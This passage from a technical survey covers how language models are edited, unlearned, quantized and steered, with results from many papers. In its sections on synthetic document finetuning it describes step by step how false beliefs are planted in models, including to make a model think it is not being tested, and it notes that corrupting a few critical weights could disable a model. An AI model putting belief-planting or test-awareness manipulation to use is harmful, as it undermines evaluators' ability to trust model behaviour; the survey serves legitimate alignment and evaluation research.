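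*QUAIL* (2026) uses this arithmetic to explain why rounding can reverse unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Unlearning methods usually keep changes to the weights small to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

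The table shows part of their results for the Harry Potter novels. Each score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matched the original. Gradient ascent is fine-tuning in reverse, which makes the text less probable. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to treat the text as an answer to avoid.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
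| Fine-tuned on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with training on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Gradient ascent alone withstood rounding only because it had ruined the model, which also scored 0 on related material it was supposed to keep. Two more advanced rounding methods, GPTQ and AWQ, restored about as much knowledge of news articles as simple rounding did.

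*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changed each weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001. The 4-bit intervals were about 0.00084 wide, so only about one weight in 800 would move to a new interval. After rounding, scores on questions about hazardous biology rose by 0.06 to 0.07, a smaller recovery than in the Harry Potter experiment.

An obvious remedy is to make larger changes. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network with the strongest gradients for the unwanted text. With this method, the first gradient-ascent model in the table scored 16.4 instead of 75.6 after 4-bit rounding. But its score on related material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5.

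Rounding weakens some newer unlearning methods less. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely withstands both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised one measure of how much the model remembered of news articles from 19.4 to 28.8, still below the 35.4 scored by a model trained without those articles. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still finds that 4-bit rounding generally weakens unlearning more than 8-bit rounding.

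### Rounding and knowledge edits

Edits that add facts can survive rounding better, depending on the editing method, the rounding method and the order in which they are applied. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-3 8B in batches of 50 facts and combined each of three editing methods with 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, in both orders. To edit an already rounded model, they converted it back to a higher precision, edited it and then rounded it again, so every edit went through rounding. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded, calculated from their error scores.

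| Editing method | AWQ, better order | AWQ, worse order | GPTQ, better order | GPTQ, worse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 95 | 79 | 43 |
| MEMIT | 93 | 92 | 84 | 81 |
| LoRA | 100 | 92 | 58 | 21 |

Editing before rounding generally worked better with GPTQ, but rounding first generally worked better with AWQ. The failures would not have shown up on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where all six combinations scored 58–59% in the better order.

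Editing a model that stays in 4-bit form appears to be harder. *CACHE-UK* (2026) tested edits to financial facts, and existing methods succeeded on 12–22% of test questions and the new method on 28%. The original ROME and MEMIT papers reported much higher success rates, but they used other models and questions, so rounding to 4 bits may explain only part of the difference.

An operator can avoid much of the damage by storing the edit separately from the weights. *LadderEdit* (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and kept each as a pair of LoRA matrices. Rounding those matrices to 8 bits lowered the average score only from 0.94 to 0.93. When the edit is stored separately, the size of the rounding steps depends on the edit's own numbers rather than on the much larger original weights. A steering vector also avoids this kind of rounding if the operator rounds only the weights, because the program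 adds the vector to activations, which keep their higher precision. The operator should still retest the vector, since rounding the weights slightly changes the activations.

### Identical prompts with different answers

Limited precision also makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

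Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and how the software splits up each sum depends on the batch size. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's logits. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ too.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Repeating a matrix multiplication on the same batch gave exactly the same result every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the differences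 come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

The researchers fixed the problem by rewriting three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the server down, and a test with the smaller Qwen3-8B took 42 seconds instead of 26.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger slowdown, with operations of this kind reducing the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. Its alternative keeps the fast operations and fixes the batch size. The server processes each prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy tokens while it generates the answers. This was 15–324% faster than the rewritten operations, though it wastes computation when the server has few users. The guarantee of identical answers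 holds only for the same hardware, software and number format.

Hardware differences can affect benchmark scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models in 12 set-ups that differed in the type and number of chips and the batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation across set-ups of up to 9% with a common 16-bit format and almost zero with 32-bit numbers.

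An operator can't use this variation to choose an answer, but it makes edits harder to test. If accuracy falls by two points after an edit, a researcher has to check that changing the batch size wouldn't shift the unedited model's score by as much.

### Single weights that matter

Most weights can change a little without much effect, but a few cannot. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other very large weights lowered accuracy only to 69.2%. Each model examined had at most six of these "super weights", all in the second matrix of an MLP and mostly in early layers.

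The super weight multiplies a neuron activation that is already large, producing an enormous activation in the residual stream that persists through the later layers. One effect is to lower the probabilities of common words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous activation by hand recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

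Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. They found no effect in five others and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But they chose the weights in those five by size alone, while Yu and colleagues had looked for the activations that super weights produce. Subramanian and colleagues may therefore have missed super weights in those models.

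The same researchers found evidence that such important weights may not be useful for changing what a model does. When they trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B (between 100 and 8,192 of them) on a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, found a different group of critical weights. They scored each weight θ by −θ · ∂L/∂θ, where L is the loss, so a score far from zero requires both a large weight and a steep gradient. Setting about 1,500 of these critical weights to zero in Llama-3.2-3B, or 0.5 in every million, brought the model's results on most tests close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient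 alone did far less damage. Most of the critical weights were in the last layers, unlike super weights. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration of importance in a very small number of sub-networks, in models that send each token through a few of many.

These findings are more useful for protecting a model than for steering it. For example, Yu and colleagues made simple rounding work much better by keeping the few critical numbers at high precision. Someone who can cause hardware faults might also disable a model by corrupting a few critical weights.

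### Whether and where a model runs

Hardware gives much firmer control over whether a model runs than over what it does. An operator can cut the power or restrict access to the chips and to the files that hold the weights. A chip that checks its own location could stop working outside approved places. These controls require no knowledge of what the weights mean, and unlike prompts, they don't depend on the model interpreting them correctly. But they act on the whole model at once, so they can't, for example, change the temperature it gives for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F. They also have no effect on copies of the weights that run on other people's machines.

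Customers may also want to check that a provider is running the model it promised, including any edits. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this is simple when results are exactly reproducible, because a checker can run the model again and compare the results. In practice, providers use different chips and software. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can each give the same result every time even though their results differ from each other. A small numerical difference therefore doesn't prove that someone has changed the model.

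### When the device level can be ignored

People who edit weights or write prompts normally assume that the hardware computes correctly. Lynch (2024), in *Abstraction in Neural Networks*, proves conditions under which a fault-free description is accurate for a network whose parts can fail. The proof concerns spiking networks, a simplified model of the brain in which each neuron either fires or doesn't. A neuron fires if the weights of its connections from firing neurons add up to at least its threshold h.

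Lynch starts from a reliable network and builds a faulty one with m copies of every neuron. If two neurons were connected in the original, every copy of the first connects to every copy of the second, with the original weight divided by m. Let s_V be the smallest share of any neuron's copies that survive, and let s_E allow for broken connections, so that each copy still receives at least s_V · s_E · m working connections from surviving copies of each neighbour. Lynch then lowers each threshold from h to s_V · s_E · h.

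Suppose one neuron feeds another with weight 1, and the second has a threshold of 1. With m = 4, s_V = 3/4 and s_E = 2/3, each connection has a weight of 1/4 and the new threshold is 1/2. If the first neuron fires, each copy of the second receives at least two working signals, which add up to 1/2, so every surviving copy fires. Lynch extends this step by step to the whole network, showing that whenever a neuron fires in the reliable network, at least s_V · m of its copies fire in the faulty one.

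Lower thresholds can also make neurons fire when they shouldn't. Lynch therefore defines a second reliable network, with the lower thresholds but no copies, and proves that if a neuron stays silent there, all its copies stay silent in the faulty network. Lynch's results guarantee nothing for an input that reaches the lower threshold but not the original one.

In some networks, no input falls into this gap. If a neuron has five inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 4, then s_V = 15/16 and s_E = 14/15 lower the threshold to 3.5. No whole number of inputs lies between 3.5 and 4, so the two reliable networks behave identically, and either one correctly describes the faulty network. But with three inputs and a threshold of 2, the shares from the first example lower the threshold to 1, so a single input can make the neuron fire when it should take two.

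Lynch's definitions allow negative weights, but the proof holds only when there are none. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 has two active inputs, with weights 2 and −1. The total is 1, so the neuron fires. If half the copies supplying the positive input fail and all those supplying the negative input survive, the total falls to 1 − 1 = 0. This is below the lowered threshold of 1/2, so no copy of the neuron fires. The theorem also covers only permanent failures that occur before the run begins. It doesn't apply directly to transformers, which have many negative weights and no deliberate copies of their neurons.

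A similar condition does hold for a transformer's choice of token. If device effects change each logit by at most ε, and the highest logit exceeds the next by more than 2ε, the most probable token stays the same. An operator can then ignore those effects for that token, but not when the top logits are nearly tied, as they were when some answers about Feynman continued with "Queens" and others with "New York City".

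## Whether an edited fact is used and believed

After an edit, a model that gives the new answer may have learned the new fact, or only a response to one particular wording. Asking about the fact indirectly, arguing against it or setting a task that depends on it shows which has happened. Methods that compute an edit from a single sentence often fail these tests. Training on thousands of varied documents works better but has its own side effects.

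### What else has to change

Most facts imply others. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the tower must also be in France and its visitors must pay in euros. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

An edit often leaves open what the consequences are. Seattle got the Space Needle for the 1962 World's Fair, so if the tower stands in Paris, either the fair took place there or Paris built the tower for some other reason. Slocum and colleagues give a harder example, the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Would a year on Earth still be the same length? If the Sun's pull falls with the nth power of distance, a planet on a circular orbit of radius r has a year of length T, where

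T² = 4π² · r^(n+1) / k

and k sets the strength of the pull. With n = 3, a suitable k keeps Earth's year at 365 days. But Saturn, which is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun, would then need 90 years for an orbit instead of 29. Strictly speaking it would never complete one, because under an inverse-cube law the slightest disturbance sends a planet spiralling inwards or outwards.

A model that had accepted the claim could reasonably give any of these answers. If a test accepts only one, it partly measures whether the model can guess the test author's assumptions. An operator can reduce this problem by describing the changed world in more detail, but ROME and AlphaEdit can't take such a description as input because each edit links one subject to one new value.

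### Scores in realistic question answering

Until recently, even tests of the edited question were too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. They took the questions a model got wrong, edited in the right answer to each, and asked again. Under the scoring procedure common in earlier work, six editing methods succeeded 96.8% of the time on average in Llama-2-7B. When the model had to answer as it would for a user, the average was 38.5%. The edits were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the scoring.

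The older procedure uses teacher forcing, in which the test program supplies the correct answer while the model is producing its own. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", but the model begins with "Beyoncé". The program replaces this with "BC", and the model continues with "Jean". The model then gives "is" instead of "and", the program corrects that too, and the model finishes with "Toby Gad". Three of the five words match, for a score of 60%. Without the corrections, the model writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

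The program also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid any text after that point. One edited model, when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, with task instructions before each question, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1% when the model had to continue from its own words. On a stricter measure, its score fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the model also had to end its answer itself. Part of that second drop reflects trouble with stopping more than failure to store the fact, since a model that repeats Röntgen's name has evidently stored it, though a user would still find the answer hard to use.

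The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B in percent. For the last two columns, Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | Older scoring, one edit | Realistic scoring, one edit | Realistic scoring, 1,000 edits | Specificity after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
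| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

No method both stored the new answers and preserved the rest. Fine-tuning kept about half of the new answers but ruined nearly everything else. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate table, left everything else intact because its edits hardly ever took effect. Across three models, the average success rate after 1,000 edits was about 9%. MEMIT did best when all 1,000 edits were applied together, but its success rate was still below 30% in Llama-3-8B. The comparison doesn't include AlphaEdit, which works better over long series of edits.

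Real updates arrive in much larger numbers. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called WikiBigEdit from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has over 500,000 question-answer pairs and can grow as people change the database. They used it to compare editing methods with retrieval and continual fine-tuning, the obvious alternatives for an operator who only wants current answers. Using real changes also avoids some of the trouble with ripple effects, because what else changed is a matter of fact.

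### Negated questions

An edit can tie an answer to a name largely regardless of the rest of the sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

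After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer after the ordinary sentence in 95.6% of CounterFact cases and after the negated sentence in 73.1%. On ZsRE the figures were 94.2% and 87.5%. The researchers also reversed the experiment by making the edits with negated sentences, such as one stating that a woman's mother language is not English. In 83.0% of CounterFact cases, the model then completed the ordinary sentence with the answer that the edit had denied.

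This is largely because these methods act at the last token of the subject's name, which cannot attend to later words. The activations at "Darrieux" are therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not", and the edited layers push equally towards "English". Only computation at later tokens can account for the "not".

Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four of their datasets. On one dataset, Wiki-CounterFact, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer to only 4–8% of negated sentences, compared with 65–78% of ordinary ones. Unedited language models also tend to handle negation badly, so a useful control would be to measure how often the unedited model says that Darrieux's mother language is not French.

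In a second test, which avoids negation, the researchers showed edited models the complete new statement and asked whether it was true or false. After editing with each of nine methods, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer for 65–94% of CounterFact sentences but labelled only 27–37% of the new statements true. This gap is strong evidence that the edits changed a response and little else.

### When the old answer returns

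An edited model can also give the new answer to a plain question but return to the old one after certain text. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call such an edit superficial. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model names Trump when given the plain prompt, but names Biden when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before it.

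Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text on Llama3-8B. With AlphaEdit, the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about it, in 68.2% after repetitions of it, and in 34.5% after a question that contained it. For MEMIT, the figures were 52.8%, 40.2% and 37.2%. The test set was built from cases in which such a reversal had occurred, so these figures are not failure rates for edits in general. The opening text also names the old answer, which might sway a model even about unedited facts. The figures are better evidence that high efficacy does not protect against the old answer returning, since both methods had scored 100% on efficacy.

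Xie and colleagues traced the reversals mainly to particular attention heads in later layers. These heads still carried the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its next token. Editors such as MEMIT change MLPs in earlier layers and leave these heads untouched, so they add the new fact without removing the old one.

### Training on documents from a changed world

Synthetic document finetuning presents the fact in many settings instead of one sentence. Slocum and colleagues compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit on belief depth, their term for how much a planted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B.

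Each fact began as a "universe context", the description of a changed world from which SDF starts. Its background and supporting reasons settle some of the questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as what happens to the length of the year. For the prompting method, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best one for each fact. SDF had more steps:

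1. A language model lists types of document and thinks of specific documents of each type.
2. It writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, then criticises and revises them.
3. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and leave the marker out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to produce it.
4. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tune the model on the mixture with LoRA.

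The marker and the web text stop the model from bringing up the planted fact when it is irrelevant. Without them, a model taught a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in healthcare policy. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Variety in the training documents mattered most for whether the model used the fact. After training on 40,000 texts that only paraphrased the universe context, the model answered direct questions about as well as before but applied the fact much less often in other tasks. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference.

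Even when a document opened by stating that it was synthetic and meant to plant a falsehood, this weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible facts. But training failed when it used example chats in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Without those instructions, the model went back to the real fact. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role rather than what it says in its own voice.

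### How deep the planted facts went

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, even in tasks several steps removed from the fact. One model that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. SDF models also gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although their training documents were all in English.

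Prompted models often dropped the claim when the researchers told them to distrust it, while SDF models mostly kept it. In debates, SDF models often argued back and cited details from the universe context. AlphaEdit did poorly on every kind of test, sometimes implanting one part or consequence of a story but not a coherent whole.

SDF's success depended on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

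| Kind of claim | Example | How SDF did |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly used and defended; no claim detected by the stricter probe |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly used and defended; three of five claims escaped the stricter probe |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly used and defended, but detected by the stricter probe |
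| Claim against basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Used less reliably, often abandoned under scrutiny, and detected |

Results for the first kind are the least impressive, because the unedited model already assigned fairly high probability to many of these claims. Across all 24 facts, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false option explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most measures. An operator can therefore use this probability to estimate how hard an edit will be before generating any documents.

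Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the planted claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One answer mentioned that 350°F is the common advice for baking cakes but still concluded 450°F. This may be due more to how developers train reasoning than to the strength of the planted claims, since ordinary training seldom rewards a model for questioning what it has learned.

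The researchers first trained linear probes on activations from ordinary true and false statements. With both prompting and SDF, the probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. For a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not planted. They then trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some planted facts were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising what came from synthetic documents. It still identified most of the false claims, whichever method had planted them, except for the most plausible SDF claims.

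However, a probe's ability to detect edited facts does not prove that the model disbelieves them. When the researchers analyzed the probe with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how ordinary a text seems. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than normal web text, so the probe may have responded to their tone.

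### Whether the comparison is fair

AlphaEdit was designed to replace single values, not to plant stories. Slocum and colleagues had to cut each story into statements that the method could use, and they describe a dilemma over how much to include in each one. A short statement such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too bare for the model to connect with the rest of the story, but a longer one brings other material into the activations at the end of the subject's name, which the method uses as its key. Rewriting each claim in many ways did not consistently help. SDF also trained the model on about 20 million tokens of text, so the experiment compares different amounts of information as well as different methods.

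We can therefore learn little from these results about how well AlphaEdit changes a single value. But Liu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues tested it on short statements, the kind it was designed for, and still found that the model gave the new answer even when the statement was negated, and that the old answer could return. The choice of facts therefore can't be the only reason for AlphaEdit's poor results.

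Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a fact if the fact generalises, withstands challenge and resembles true statements in the activations, but a model that played a role consistently enough might pass all three tests. They checked one version of this by telling a model to pretend that a claim was true. The model did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, unlike most SDF models. However, the SDF model that used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems could also identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes that establishing what a model believes is much the same problem after SDF as for any other model, because role-play and changes of context can mislead in both cases.

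The purpose of an edit determines how much it matters whether the model believes the edited fact. A company that corrects a product's price only needs the model to give the right answers. To see how a model behaves when it thinks it is not being tested, researchers who insert that claim need to know that the model believes it and isn't just acting as if it were true.

### Later work on planted beliefs

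A model may recall a planted fact when asked directly but not use it in later tasks. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that this happened often and was one of the biggest difficulties at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They got better results by dropping the marker, by dropping the web text in some experiments, and by writing documents closer to the task. For example, for a test that involved rewriting TypeScript code, documents about European rules for TypeScript would work better than documents about European programming rules in general.

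That remedy weakens the claim to generality, because the model then trains on something close to the test. The results may also differ from the earlier ones because of the models used. Højmark and Scheurer mostly used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and after SDF, 2–10% of gpt-oss-120b's answers trailed off into random text instead of ending properly.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a stranger side effect they call reality drift. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing AI systems with unusual traits, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* 53%, up from 3%. The documents had nothing to do with either. Putting a marker in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, removed most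 of the drift but also weakened the intended trait.

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a finished chat model on raw documents. They therefore trained the base model, the version before chat training, and added the resulting weight change to the chat model. They call this method grafting, and it is a form of task arithmetic. The table shows average results for five false claims in Qwen3-14B. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the probability the model gave that real things were real and the probability it gave that invented things were real.

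| Model | Belief in the planted claims | General ability | Gap between real and invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| SDF on the chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Grafting made the model believe the claims slightly less firmly than ordinary SDF did, but it lowered general ability by less than one point, compared with 15 for ordinary SDF. Stopping ordinary SDF at a similar level of belief still lowered general ability by more than 12 points, so the weaker belief does not explain grafting's smaller drop.

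Another approach tries to avoid a new training run for every fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing each document's fact before it between special markers. They then put new facts between the markers and counted an answer as a success only if it agreed with the fact without attributing it to the prompt. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

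They also looked for signs of disbelief by translating activations from the middle layers into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they came up no more often than for true facts. Yet the trained model dropped false claims after repeated objections more often than models trained with ordinary SDF did, especially when the claims contradicted basic knowledge.

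Reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for following the fact and never mentioning the prompt raised the success rate on most tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this reward is almost the same as their measure of belief, so the model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. In a first practical trial, they tried using the markers to change whether a model believed it was being tested. The markers did not clearly work better than the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

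## How well each kind of edit steers behaviour

Researchers can test a fact edited into a model by checking for a definite answer, but steering usually has a looser aim, such as bringing up a topic, keeping a tone or refusing harmful requests, so they have to judge whole answers. Since 2025, several studies have compared prompts, activation edits and weight edits on the same tests. Prompts have mostly worked best, though some prompts fail when a user argues against them.

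### Steering towards a topic

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could work a given concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. The tests used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. The concepts came from a public list of SAE feature descriptions. The training data for each concept were 72 answers containing it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model.

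A judge model gave every steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: containing the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The total is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 0 if any of the three is 0. An example comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who used the same scoring. They steered a model towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which makes 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

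In AxBench, each model answered ten instructions per concept. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five. They also measured how well some methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

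| Method | What it changes | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B | Steering, average | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.68 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
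| SAE feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | Activations | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. Full fine-tuning required too much compute to run on every model and concept, so its score covers only the small model and the first 20 concepts.

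Whether a method edits activations or weights does not determine its rank. LoReFT, which edits activations, did better than LoRA, which edits weights. The gap is bigger between methods that trained on the wanted answers and methods that took a direction from existing activations. Prompting did best, even though the researchers could adjust the strength of steering vectors for each concept and had no such setting for prompts. It was also the only method that improved much in the larger model.

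A direction that detects a concept well can be almost useless for steering towards it. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but scored only 0.098 on steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues also replaced each SAE feature with the one that best separated the training examples. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A direction can track a concept without being the one that later layers respond to, just as a probe can succeed on information the network never uses.

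### A defence of sparse autoencoders

AxBench took the names of its SAE features from an automatic labelling system. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas, and that this partly explains the poor scores. If a feature labelled "apple trees" responds to the word "apple", steering with it will produce little about orchards.

Jørgensen and Hansen therefore labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and used that share to predict the post's tags. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. On several forums, steering with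 these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still did better.

The rebuttal shows that some SAE features steer well, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. AxBench started with each concept and tested an SAE feature chosen for it. Jørgensen and Hansen instead kept the best-matched pairs of topic and feature, so an operator who wants a topic outside that selection may find no useful feature. They also reused LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new topics. Prompting scored higher on those topics than on the old ones, probably because one-word tags are easier to work into an answer. LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

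They say they improved on AxBench by choosing a separate strength for each feature, because AxBench, they say, used one strength for all. But Wu, Arora and colleagues write that they chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so this difference probably explains little. More instructions and a finer range of strengths may have helped.

Work by Jørgensen and Hansen suggests that how well a feature detects a concept can be a guide to how well it steers. They chose features mainly by how well they predicted tags, and leaving out the check on a feature's effect made little difference. Their result may differ from AxBench's because of the labels, since a tag that many people use is more likely to match something the model represents. But the method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with the available SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage"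 that makes a model less useful in production, and consider it mainly useful for checking what a feature represents.

### Trained vectors and hostile prompts

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that much of the low score for difference-in-means vectors comes from using averaging to find the vector, rather than from the crudeness of adding one fixed vector. They still added one fixed vector, but trained it with a new objective, RePS.

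RePS uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that contains the concept. With the vector added, training makes y_c more probable relative to y by increasing

Δ = (β / |y_c|) · log P(y_c) − (1 / |y|) · log P(y)

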